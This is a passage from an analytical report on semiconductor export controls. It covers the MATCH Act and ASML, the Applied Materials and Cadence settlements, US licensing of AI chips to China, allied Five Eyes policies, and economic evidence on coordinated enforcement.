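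Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* describes a bill that would ban exports of immersion lithography machines to anyone in China and place restrictions on five named Chinese chip companies. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If the Netherlands did so, it would keep its licensing role but lose most of its discretion. If it refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to ASML's machines. ASML could hardly ignore those controls while it depends on a plant in San Diego and on American customers.

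In committee, the bill's supporters dropped a similar countrywide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which cut deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures. Lam, an American company, sells those machines, but no American company makes immersion lithography machines. Under the amended bill, most of the sales lost to the countrywide ban would be Dutch and Japanese, which fits poorly with the sponsors' talk of a level playing field.

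By July, congressional leaders were moving to put the MATCH Act and two other export control bills into the annual defence bill. Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support in Washington grew after the Megaspeed affair. Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose approval the bills needed, gave it on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

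On the morning of 8 December, the Dutch site IO+ still thought a delay was possible (*U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026). Later that day, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. The Senate would also have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

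Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said negotiators had softened the original proposal. In his reading, the softened version would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy. The defence bill also contains measures on AI chips, including tracking requirements, a role for Congress in export decisions and, McGuire said, an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell processors to China.

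Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington that week. The version of the bill he was fighting would also stop ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, Darroch reports. The Dutch government had joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on chip and AI supply chains, in June, partly hoping to convince Congress that it was a reliable partner and that further restrictions were unnecessary.

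ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* contrasts the near permanence of the proposed statutory controls with the present regulations, which an administration can change at will. Allies would gain some assurance that Washington will not trade away a restriction they have adopted at its request, but American negotiators would have less to offer them in return for aligning their controls.

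### Applied Materials: from Massachusetts through South Korea

The two largest recent settlements over chipmaking tools and software involved American companies selling to Chinese customers they knew well. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay $252.5 million over sales of ion implanters to SMIC, a customer since 2000. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

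These machines are in a lightly controlled category, and before September 2020 Applied Materials could usually ship them to SMIC without a licence. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, managers began planning another route in spring 2020 in case the rules changed. Workers in Gloucester, Massachusetts, would partly build each machine's main modules and send them, with the remaining parts, to a subsidiary in South Korea. The subsidiary would finish and test them, then ship them to China.

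On 25 September, BIS wrote to the company that it now needed a licence for such sales to SMIC. The next day a managing director told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List in December, and the first machine left Korea for SMIC in March 2021. By July 2022 the company had made 54 such shipments and attempted two more, worth about $126 million in total.

The company's trade lawyers and specialists believed that enough work in Korea would "substantially transform" the goods into Korean products. Customs officials use that test to decide a product's origin, but it does not appear in US export regulations. The company's export system automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block when a machine passed a checklist based largely on hours of labour. BIS concluded that the goods were still American, because production began in Massachusetts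 and nearly all the parts came from there. The 25 percent threshold for foreign-made machines therefore did not apply.

Under this reasoning, a company that makes the main modules abroad with foreign parts could have a much better argument than Applied Materials had. SMIC's implanters also needed an outer enclosure and an automated loading unit, which came from Singapore. Those parts were foreign-made and outside US rules, and BIS did not object to their delivery.

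BIS does not explain in its order how it discovered the shipments. Its quotations come from internal documents that the company handed over during the investigation. According to the company's securities filings, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts subpoenaed it in August 2022, a month after the last attempted shipment. American records alone could have raised suspicion, since the company was applying for licences to send implanters directly to SMIC while exporting modules of the same machines to Korea.

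The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credits its Boston office and Homeland Security Investigations in *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), but names no Korean authority. Korean customs would have held export records for every shipment, but BIS could also get copies from the subsidiary's American parent.

The penalty was the legal maximum. BIS also required two audits and imposed a suspended three-year export ban, which it can activate if the company breaks the settlement terms. The Justice Department and the US financial regulator closed their investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The fine equaled about two years of the implanter revenue the company had feared losing. Losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion a year.

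The company's emails support the US government's argument about allied competitors. In January 2021 a manager wrote that several of these competitors were "knocking on their door", meaning SMIC's, and offering immediate delivery. But the machines were sensitive mainly because SMIC was buying them. So matching lists of advanced equipment would not necessarily have stopped a Japanese company from supplying SMIC, but a shared list of forbidden buyers might have.

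### Cadence: design tools for a military university

Cadence violated export controls without using a transit country, when its Shanghai subsidiary sold and lent chip design tools to Central South CAD Center, an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American components in supercomputers that BIS linked to nuclear explosive work.

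The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* lists 56 transactions with the alias between 2015 and 2020, worth about $45 million. They covered software, ready-made circuit designs and specialised hardware for testing chip designs before manufacture. Many of the items needed no licence for most Chinese buyers, but here too the buyer's identity made the sales illegal.

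Employees in China had many signs that the customer was linked to the university. The customer's recorded street address did not exist but closely resembled one on the university's campus. Staff wrote to its representatives at university email addresses and invited them to training in France and Israel as members of the university. Engineers supervised an installation on campus, and one technician described a site as a "military based campus". In May 2015 the head of sales in China told colleagues to be careful what they called the customer because the subject was "too sensitive".

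Cadence managers outside China knew less about the customer, but enough to ask questions. In 2020, a credit manager reported that he could find nothing about the customer in English and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese. Cadence relied on the customer's payment history and exported another $15.6 million of goods.

Cadence's own lawyers in the United States recognised the connection only in September 2020, during stricter checks that followed a change in US rules on military users, and stopped sales to the customer. Cadence then agreed to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a related Chinese chip designer, and moved software and designs to it until February 2021. BIS counted this as a further violation.

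Cadence did not report what it had found. In February 2021, BIS subpoenaed the company about its Chinese business, according to its securities filings, but the settlement documents do not reveal what prompted the subpoena. The US Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* says the company received only partial credit for cooperation, in part because it did not proactively arrange interviews with certain employees in China. It credits BIS and the FBI with the investigation and mentions no foreign agency.

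Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. It faced a civil penalty of $95 million and criminal penalties of almost $118 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other, so the net total was a little over $140 million. That was about three times the value of the sales to the alias.

BIS also found that Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron had downloaded Cadence software after they were listed. Most of the downloads were unusable without a licence key, which Cadence had not supplied. A customs service could not have stopped the downloads, because the software was transferred electronically.

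### What the E5 can contribute

The E5 could probably help most by identifying buyers. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) has sent many researchers abroad, and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra think tank, reported in 2018 that some had hidden their military affiliation from host universities. British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies may hold visa records, research papers or email addresses that connect a person to NUDT, the same kind of evidence that tied Central South CAD Center to it. If one of those agencies had sent BIS a name in 2016, BIS might have questioned Cadence four years before the company's lawyers acted.

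The five can also pass intelligence to governments outside the group. Suppose British officials learn that a dealer in Singapore is collecting spare parts for an immersion machine at a listed Chinese plant. They could warn the Dutch government directly if the agency that collected the intelligence agrees. The United States could also pass intelligence through its enforcement agreements with Japan, South Korea and the EU. There is no public record of the E5 doing this for chipmaking equipment, and any of the five could do it without the E5.

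Dutch officials could act on a warning about a part only if Dutch law covered the part or its user. Much of the equipment that worries US officials reaches China through legal, openly declared sales from countries outside the Five Eyes. Better intelligence would not stop these sales unless those countries' governments also changed their rules.

Manufacturers usually know where their lithography machines are, because their engineers install them. Parts and second-hand machines are harder to track. When a chip plant in Britain or Canada closes, a dealer may buy its equipment and resell it abroad, and local customs officers can check where it goes. The E5 could usefully share the names of dealers who supply listed plants.

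None of the Five Eyes governments can inspect a factory in China without Beijing's permission. ASML's engineers can see whether a customer there is using a machine as agreed, as long as Dutch law and the customer allow them in. If Congress ends their visits, Western governments may lose one of their few sources of information about what happens to the machines after delivery.

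## When the partners' policies towards China differ

The dispute over ASML is between the United States and countries outside the Five Eyes. Within the group, the problem for joint work on AI chips is that the US government keeps changing what it wants to stop. The other four governments all trade heavily with China and have their own policies towards it.

### How US policy moved

| Date | US decision | Effect on sales to Chinese companies |
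|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 processor | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Less clear |
| July–August 2025 | Officials agree to license the H20 | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | Tighter |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
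| May 2026 | BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms need licences for AI chips | Tighter in practice |
| November 2026 | BIS extends the suspension and restricts remote access | Mixed |

Within eight months in 2025, the US government went from blocking sales of a weaker Nvidia chip to China to allowing sales of a stronger one. Nvidia had designed the weaker chip, the H20, for China to stay within earlier limits. In April the government told the company it would need a licence to sell it there. By July, Nvidia said officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Donald Trump announced that the government would take 15 percent of the revenue. In December he agreed to sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent. By published specifications, the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance.

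The January 2026 rule put that offer into the regulations. It covers chips below 21,000 units of total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), an exporter must certify that its shipments of a model to China do not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers, that no military or intelligence user will get access, even remotely, and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. The chips must also be tested in an American laboratory, so those made in Taiwan enter the United States on their way to China. The government takes its share through a 25 percent tariff, which Trump announced the day before the rule took effect.

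Many in Congress objected to the January policy. At a hearing that week, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). A week later, his committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would let Congress block such exports, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). A foreign official could therefore reasonably doubt that the policy would last.

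### Licences for 879,868 chips

BIS approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures Mast released in November 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). The companies had sought 3.4 million. The number approved is more than six times the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024.

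Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists the main buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies account for 31 percent of the total. All are on the US Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though some were added only after BIS had approved their licences, and the list does not itself restrict exports. The risk of diversion was listed as "low" in every application. Nvidia's applications also named two firms that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts", but he did not say whether BIS had approved sales to them.

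BIS says several agencies take part in its decisions, and Nvidia says the reviews took more than half a year. One financial analyst thought an approval rate of about one chip in four showed that officials were not approving everything, but BIS may have approved many buyers for fewer chips than they requested. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

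Far fewer chips arrived than BIS had approved, at least at first. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was also holding chips back. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland.

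Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). Three months of licensed trade nearly matched the $2.5 billion of servers in the whole Super Micro case.

### Did enforcement lapse?

While BIS was licensing chips for China itself, many exporters were unsure whether they needed a licence to sell to Chinese companies outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explains why. BIS first required licences for chips going to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide one. Four months later, BIS announced it would not enforce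 the Diffusion Rule.

A company selling to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could therefore find the requirement in a provision that BIS had told its officers to ignore. BIS answered in May 2026 that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. It added that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already had.

Critics took this as an admission of failure. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that the department may have let American firms sell "an untold number" of chips to Chinese companies for over a year. He points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but he has no count of the chips, and many data centres there serve customers other than Chinese companies.

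The title overstates the case, since BIS admitted no failure and the requirement never left the regulations. But the concession to data centres supports the critics, because BIS would hardly have needed it unless it thought some operators were using chips sold without a licence. A prosecutor would also struggle to show that an exporter wilfully broke the rule during those 12 months, when BIS's own announcement seemed to suspend it.

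The 2023 version applied only if the seller knew who the buyer's parent company was. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) points out that moving the requirement to a different part of the regulations removed that condition, so BIS can now impose civil penalties on a seller who did not know who the parent was.

### The rule on affiliates

For other goods, such as ordinary chipmaking tools and components, the restrictions usually depend on whether the buyer is on the Entity List. A listed company can avoid them by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. On 30 September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. If two listed Chinese firms held 30 and 25 percent of a distributor in Penang, the distributor would count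 as listed even if its own name was not on the list.

BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks, on 10 November 2025, because of trade negotiations with China, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The suspension was due to end a year later, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it until 10 January 2027. The same week, Beijing extended a suspension of its own export controls by two months, which Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) ties to the latest round of trade talks.

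In December 2026, the distributor in Penang can still buy many American goods that its owners cannot. A partner's customs service that traced the distributor's ownership for BIS would have found a violation in October 2025 but perhaps none for the same sale in December. BIS also slowed its additions to the Entity List, from 143 parties in 2025 to none in the first half of 2026.

### What the other four governments want from China

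Britain has published the fullest account of its policy. In the *China audit*, a statement to Parliament in June 2025, the foreign secretary promised to "cooperate where we can" and challenge China where Britain must. He warned of espionage, cyber-attacks and Chinese support for Russia, but called engagement unavoidable because China, including Hong Kong, is Britain's third-largest trading partner. He announced new trade dialogues and did not mention AI chips. Most of the audit is secret, so the private policy may be tougher.

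The UK government says the export licences it approved for China in 2025 were consistent with the audit, and its only specific warning to exporters about China concerned goods that might go on to Russia. In May 2025, senior licensing officials discussed export controls with China's commerce ministry in Beijing, including problems that British exporters had raised. An internal review that summer concluded that the British system was managing the risks of emerging technologies well, but called for more coordination with other countries.

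Some advisers thought Britain should keep its distance from Washington's approach. Rachel Ellehuus, a former US defence official, told a parliamentary committee that Britain could help move both Europe and the United States towards a "middle ground" on China, with limits on Chinese content in some systems and room for partnership elsewhere (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). In the same month, Britain's national security strategy warned that other states would increasingly use export controls for advantage, a description that could fit American policy as well as Chinese.

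Canada has moved closer to Beijing for reasons mostly unrelated to chips. In January 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney agreed to admit a quota of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff in exchange for lower Chinese duties on Canadian canola. Trump threatened Canada with tariffs if it went further. *US allies strengthen middle-power ties on fears of longterm isolationism* (Rao, 2026) reports that by September Carney was open to talks on ending the tariff war with Washington but still wanted to diversify Canada's ties.

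China is the largest trading partner of both Australia and New Zealand. The Australian government says its policy is to cooperate with China where it can and disagree where it must, which is nearly how Britain words its own policy. New Zealand's prime minister led a trade delegation to China in June 2025, and four months later his government put advanced chips on its control list. Neither country seems to have adopted a rule like the American one covering every company with a Chinese parent.

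### Why stop a chip that Washington might license?

Suppose BIS warns officers in Sydney about eight H200 servers, containing 64 processors, that are addressed to a distributor in Malaysia but meant for Tencent. Australia would pay for the search and storage, and it would risk a legal claim from the owner and a complaint from Beijing. BIS has licensed 150,000 chips for Tencent, so a minister in Canberra might well doubt that stopping these 64 is worth the cost and risk.

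The January rule adds to the grievance because BIS would still presume denial if an Australian dealer wanted to re-export the same processors to the same customer. BIS has also penalized allied companies for selling products that look less sensitive than AI processors. Miller & Chevalier report that in June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch because two of its German subsidiaries had supplied Huawei with sensors and car software made with American technology. The cases differ legally because Huawei is on the Entity List and Tencent is not, but that explanation may not satisfy an ally.

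Supporters of joint enforcement can reply that licensed sales differ from smuggling, even when the chips are identical. With a licence, officials know how many chips went to which company, and they can refuse the next order if the buyer breaks the conditions. Smugglers may sell to buyers who could never get a licence. FDD cites reporting that the Chinese military sought Nvidia chips for units that work on nuclear weapons and cyber-attacks. Even with licensing, ordinary companies still have reason to buy smuggled chips, which avoid the tariff, the American quantity limits and Beijing's restrictions on imports.

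This reply is convincing for Blackwell processors, which BIS does not license for China. The servers in the Taiwanese case contained Blackwell chips, and a partner that stopped a similar shipment would be supporting a ban that the United States has kept. For the H200, the argument depends on how seriously BIS applies its own conditions, and it is not reassuring that every application in the file carries a "low" risk rating. Australian officers would still have their own reason to act if the exporter had lied on the customs declaration, regardless of US policy on the chip.

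There is little sign that the American reversals changed what the partners did. New Zealand extended its chip controls twice while Washington was licensing more sales to China. British seizures of strategic goods were already falling before the H200 licences.

None of the four partners appears to have publicly refused an American request or cited the H200 licences as a reason for doing less, but an official who gave such a request low priority would be unlikely to announce it. The best-documented reduction in contact is the Commerce Department's own reported cutback of March 2025.

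### Strains on intelligence sharing

Some political quarrels since 2025 have affected the intelligence agencies. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, ordered agencies not to share information on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with any foreign government, including the Five Eyes partners, according to a CBS News report based on unnamed American officials (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025).

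That November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because it believed American strikes on them were illegal. The prime minister's office did not deny it, according to Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes*. Two Democrats on the House intelligence committee, Himes and Castro (2025), asked Gabbard whether the report was true. Their letter also quotes the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, who had said publicly that they were sharing less with Washington. The Dutch statement is the firmest evidence, because named officials made it, but the Netherlands is not in the Five Eyes. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend among allies towards more autonomy in intelligence.

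There is no public evidence that these disputes affected export enforcement. The British suspension concerned intelligence that could lead to people's deaths, and a tip about a shipment of servers raises no comparable legal problem. The American order is a closer parallel. If Washington treats chip licences as part of its negotiations with Beijing, it might similarly withhold information about them from its partners, although there is no evidence that it has.

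The Trofimov case suggests that police cooperation can survive a serious political quarrel, since the arrest the FBI praised came several months into the tariff war between Canada and the United States.

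## Measuring what coordination adds

Governments have more reason to keep cooperating through political disputes if cooperation achieves something they could not achieve separately. When several supplier countries adopt the same control, a buyer has fewer legal sources, and if those countries also help each other enforce it, illegal purchases become harder too. The E5 mainly works on enforcement, but most economic research is about the effect of adopting the same controls.

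During the Cold War, Japan and Norway both belonged to CoCom and restricted advanced machine tools. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union still bought Japanese tools for making quieter submarine propellers, worth $17 million according to The Foreign Service Journal (2025). A Toshiba subsidiary sold the machines, describing them in its export papers as simpler models, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Both countries had the right rule, but their officials did not discover in time that the papers were false.

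### When several countries adopt the same controls

The newest estimate comes from Fan, Handley and Limão (2026), in *Export Controls and the Economics of National Security*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They combined US control classifications and licensing data with a model of production and trade in which industries buy from one another and goods have civilian and military uses. They then compared a world without special controls on adversaries with one where only the United States has them and one where several countries do. According to Nordqvist (2026), in *Export controls work differently when trading partners act together*, coordinated controls reduced the targeted countries' imports of controlled goods substantially more than US controls alone did.

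The result comes from a simulation, not a count of shipments that a real rule stopped, so it depends on how well the model represents buyers' ability to switch suppliers.

They also estimated how much the controls add to the cost of exporting from the United States. The extra cost was 15 to 29 log points lower for sales to members of multilateral export control regimes. A log point is a hundredth of a difference in natural logarithms:

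gap in log points = 100 × ln(cost of selling to a non-member ÷ cost of selling to a member)

A gap of 15 log points means that selling to a non-member costs about 1.16 (e^0.15) times as much as selling to an otherwise identical member. If supplying the member costs $100, supplying the non-member costs $116. At 29 log points, it costs $134. Nordqvist warns against reading the figure as a tariff or as a percentage fall in shipments. Trade usually changes by a larger percentage than cost. If each extra 1 percent of cost reduced trade by 5 percent, a common assumption, even 15 log points would cut trade by about half.

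The estimate covers American trade with countries inside the regimes, which often qualify for easier licensing, and does not measure how often authorities catch smugglers.

The same is true of *Multilateral Export Control Regimes and Aggregate Exports* (Fan, Handley and Limão, 2026), which covers 1965 to 2010. The economists used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and from obstacles such as distance. Countries in the same regime traded considerably more with each other than the model otherwise predicted. The increase varied between regimes but was comparable to the effect of a preferential trade agreement.

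Some of that increase may have had other causes. Several central European countries, for example, joined the regimes while opening their economies to the West. Even if membership caused all of the increase, the study would not help much in judging the E5, whose members belonged to the main regimes long before they met in Ottawa.

### What China bought after the American controls

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study by European Commission researchers, examines four rounds of US controls, from June 2020 to November 2023, in which the United States acted first and largely alone. It uses monthly exports from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024, under 32 customs codes for chips, wafers and chipmaking equipment.

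The method compares changes in exports of controlled products to China with changes in exports of the same products to other countries and of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. The first comparison accounts for worldwide swings in demand for a product, and the second accounts for general changes in trade with China.

| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
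|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | Down 22 or 36 percent, depending on the method |
| European Union | Up 139 percent | No clear change |
| Japan | Up 65 percent | Down 16 percent, on weak evidence |
| Singapore | Up 94 percent | Up 37 percent |
| Taiwan | Down 38 percent | Down 26 percent |
| South Korea, Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |

Across the six economies other than the United States, equipment exports to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. (The researchers' model gave a coefficient of 0.508, or about 51 log points, which shows how far log points and percentages diverge when a change is large.)

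The researchers reasonably conclude that coordinated controls may work better than unilateral ones, but their estimated 66 percent increase probably overstates how much trade the American controls diverted. China was building chip plants with state support, and if its demand for the controlled machines rose faster than its demand for other goods, the estimate would include that difference as an effect of the controls. When the researchers allowed for changes in China's demand for broader groups of products, the estimated increase fell to about 37 percent. American equipment exports did not clearly fall, which suggests that China was buying more machines overall, not just replacing American ones.

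The timing of the increase also complicates the case for coordination, because it was largest after November 2023, when Japan and the Netherlands already had their own controls. Bonnet and colleagues think that Chinese companies were stockpiling in case the rules tightened again. Buyers had months of warning between the allies' understanding with Washington and the allies' new rules. Coordination takes time, and governments that announce a control before they can apply it may temporarily increase the sales they want to stop.

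Customs data reveal even less about enforcement. The codes do not separate the machines that Japan and the Netherlands restrict from those they allow, and most of the extra sales were probably legal. The 32 codes also exclude servers, the goods in the largest AI chip smuggling cases. Bonnet and colleagues looked for rerouting through Southeast Asia. American exports of chips and equipment to the region showed no clear change, but other countries' equipment exports there rose 21 to 36 percent. Some of those machines may have continued to China, while others went to new factories in the region. The researchers do not treat the increase as proof of violations.

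A unilateral control can sometimes achieve much of what a coordinated one would. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a 2007 US rule on sales to China of goods with possible military uses. The United States had planned to cover 77 customs codes but dropped 18 after a review, so the researchers could compare Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods under the dropped codes. The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, relative to their earlier average. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent, so other suppliers did not make up for the loss.

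American rules can also change what foreign companies sell. Bonnet and colleagues cite a study that found Japan's exports of high-end semiconductors to China fell after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Taiwan's decline in the table fits this pattern. A matching national control adds less where American rules already bind a supplier.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) found that American suppliers affected by export controls stopped selling to the targeted Chinese companies. The suppliers lost profits, market value and jobs, while the Chinese companies rearranged their supply chains.

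### A simple model of deterrence

To see what joint enforcement could add, suppose that a smuggler cares only about money and compares the expected gain with the expected loss. The smuggler goes ahead if

G > p × L

where G is the profit from a successful shipment, p is the probability of getting caught, and L is everything the smuggler would lose in that case, including the profit.

In this example with invented numbers, a smuggler buys servers for $4 million and can sell them in China for $5 million, so G is $1 million. If officers catch the shipment, the smuggler loses the servers, the profit, and another $5 million in fines, legal costs and time in prison, so L is $10 million. The shipment is worth attempting if the probability of getting caught is below 10 percent.

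Now suppose that 1,000 crates described as "computer parts" leave a port in a month and ten of them contain smuggled servers. Officers have time to open 50. If they choose at random, each crate has a 5 percent chance of inspection. The expected loss is $500,000, so the smuggler goes ahead.

A partner then sends a list of suspicious buyers, which matches 200 of the crates, including eight of the ten smuggled ones. If officers open 50 of those 200, they should find two smuggled consignments a month instead of one every two months, without the port hiring another inspector. A smuggler who does not know which buyers are on the list faces a 20 percent chance of getting caught and an expected loss of $2 million.

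The smuggler can still choose another port. Suppose a detour through a country that does not cooperate adds $200,000 in freight and commissions but keeps the risk at 5 percent.

| Route | Chance of getting caught | Expected loss | Extra cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual port, no shared information | 5% | $0.5 million | None | $0.5 million profit |
| Usual port, shared information | 20% | $2 million | None | $1 million loss |
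| Detour through an uncooperative country | 5% | $0.5 million | $0.2 million | $0.3 million profit |

Cooperation has cost the smuggler $200,000 but has not stopped the shipment. It would stop the shipment only if the detour cost more than $500,000 or if the other country also became riskier. The benefit of a partnership therefore depends on how much smugglers need its members' ports, banks and suppliers. Smugglers of advanced machine parts may need a dealer in Britain or the United States. Known smuggling routes for AI servers mostly bypass Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, so better checks in those countries would add almost nothing to the smuggler's costs. A tip from one of the four to Malaysia could still make smuggling through Malaysia riskier.

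More members would close more routes but also increase the risk of a leak. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, an issue brief, describes reports that Russia has used information sharing in the Wassenaar Arrangement to collect intelligence. A smuggler who learns of a tip can move the goods before anyone inspects them, so sharing the tip with the wrong government could reduce p.

Tips are also useful only if someone can act on them. The International Working Group on Russian Sanctions (2024), an expert group linked to Stanford University, called for better multilateral cooperation but also judged that the coalition's enforcement agencies, including those in the United States, were not adequately equipped. In the hypothetical port, officers who could open only five crates would have a 2 percent chance of finding any particular consignment, even with the partner's list.

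Penalties matter as much as detection in this model. If a company earned a 40 percent profit on each sale and its only risk was BIS's maximum fine of twice the transaction's value, it would stop selling only if it expected at least a 20 percent chance of getting caught. The risk of a criminal charge or a ban on buying American goods would lower that threshold.

Smugglers respond to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk. Secret cooperation among the E5 countries can therefore help officers intercept a shipment without discouraging the next smuggler. Publicizing a successful case could deter more people, but it might also reveal how officers found the shipment.

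### Why the E5's effect is hard to measure

The E5 governments have not published counts of the tips they exchanged before or after June 2023. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the agreement increased cooperation or only gave a name to exchanges that would have happened anyway.

Seizures are a poor measure of smuggling because they depend on both the amount of smuggling and the share that officers catch. Suppose a country seizes 100 shipments one year and 150 the next. If officers catch 5 percent of smuggled shipments in both years, smuggling has grown from 2,000 shipments to 3,000. But if they catch 5 percent in the first year and 15 percent in the second, smuggling has halved to 1,000. The official seizure figures are the same in both cases. Falling seizures, like Britain's since 2023, are equally ambiguous.

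Wider controls can also produce more seizures. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to the US Census Bureau working paper *CTRL+EXP+DEL*. Officers can lawfully stop more shipments, even if they are no better at choosing which ones to stop.

National budgets changed during the same period. By September 2024, US agencies had committed about $164 million from Ukraine-related funding to sanctions and export controls on Russia, according to *Russia Sanctions and Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The money went partly to staff and investigative tools. If BIS opened more cases in 2024, the cause might have been new US investigators, tips from Canada, or both. The G7 enforcement group, the American technology strike force and Britain's OTSI also started work within two years of one another.

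GAO found that the agencies had not linked their objectives on Russia to measurable outcomes with targets, so they could not fully assess their own progress. The Commerce and Treasury departments agreed to set targets, while the State Department partly agreed. GAO's *Economic Sanctions* (2019) had already found that agencies studied the effects of sanctions on foreign economies but had not determined whether the sanctions worked, which the law did not require them to do. If the US government cannot fully assess its own programme, it will struggle to measure separately what its four partners added.

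Researchers with access to confidential customs records could attempt a better test by comparing the E5 countries' exports of priority goods to suspicious new companies with those of Germany and South Korea, before and after June 2023. A larger fall in the E5 countries' exports would be evidence that the group helped. But German companies could read the E5's public guidance, and the German government was receiving warnings through the G7, so the comparison might understate the benefit.

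### Figures the governments could publish

The most useful figure would be the number of cases each agency opened because of a partner's tip. It should exclude cases where the agency was already investigating the company, since a tip that confirms a suspicion adds less than one that identifies a buyer the agency didn't know about. The governments could also report how many of those cases led to a detention, a penalty or a conviction.

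Data on response times would also help measure what coordination adds. If partners usually answer within three weeks, their answers may help prosecutors but come too late for an officer trying to stop a suspect shipment that leaves in a few days. Figures on refused requests, with broad reasons such as privacy law or the protection of intelligence sources, would show whether the governments need new legislation or more staff.

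They could do all of this without naming a company. Annual totals across all five countries would reveal little about any one operation, and OTSI already publishes how many reports it receives and how many cases it refers to HMRC.

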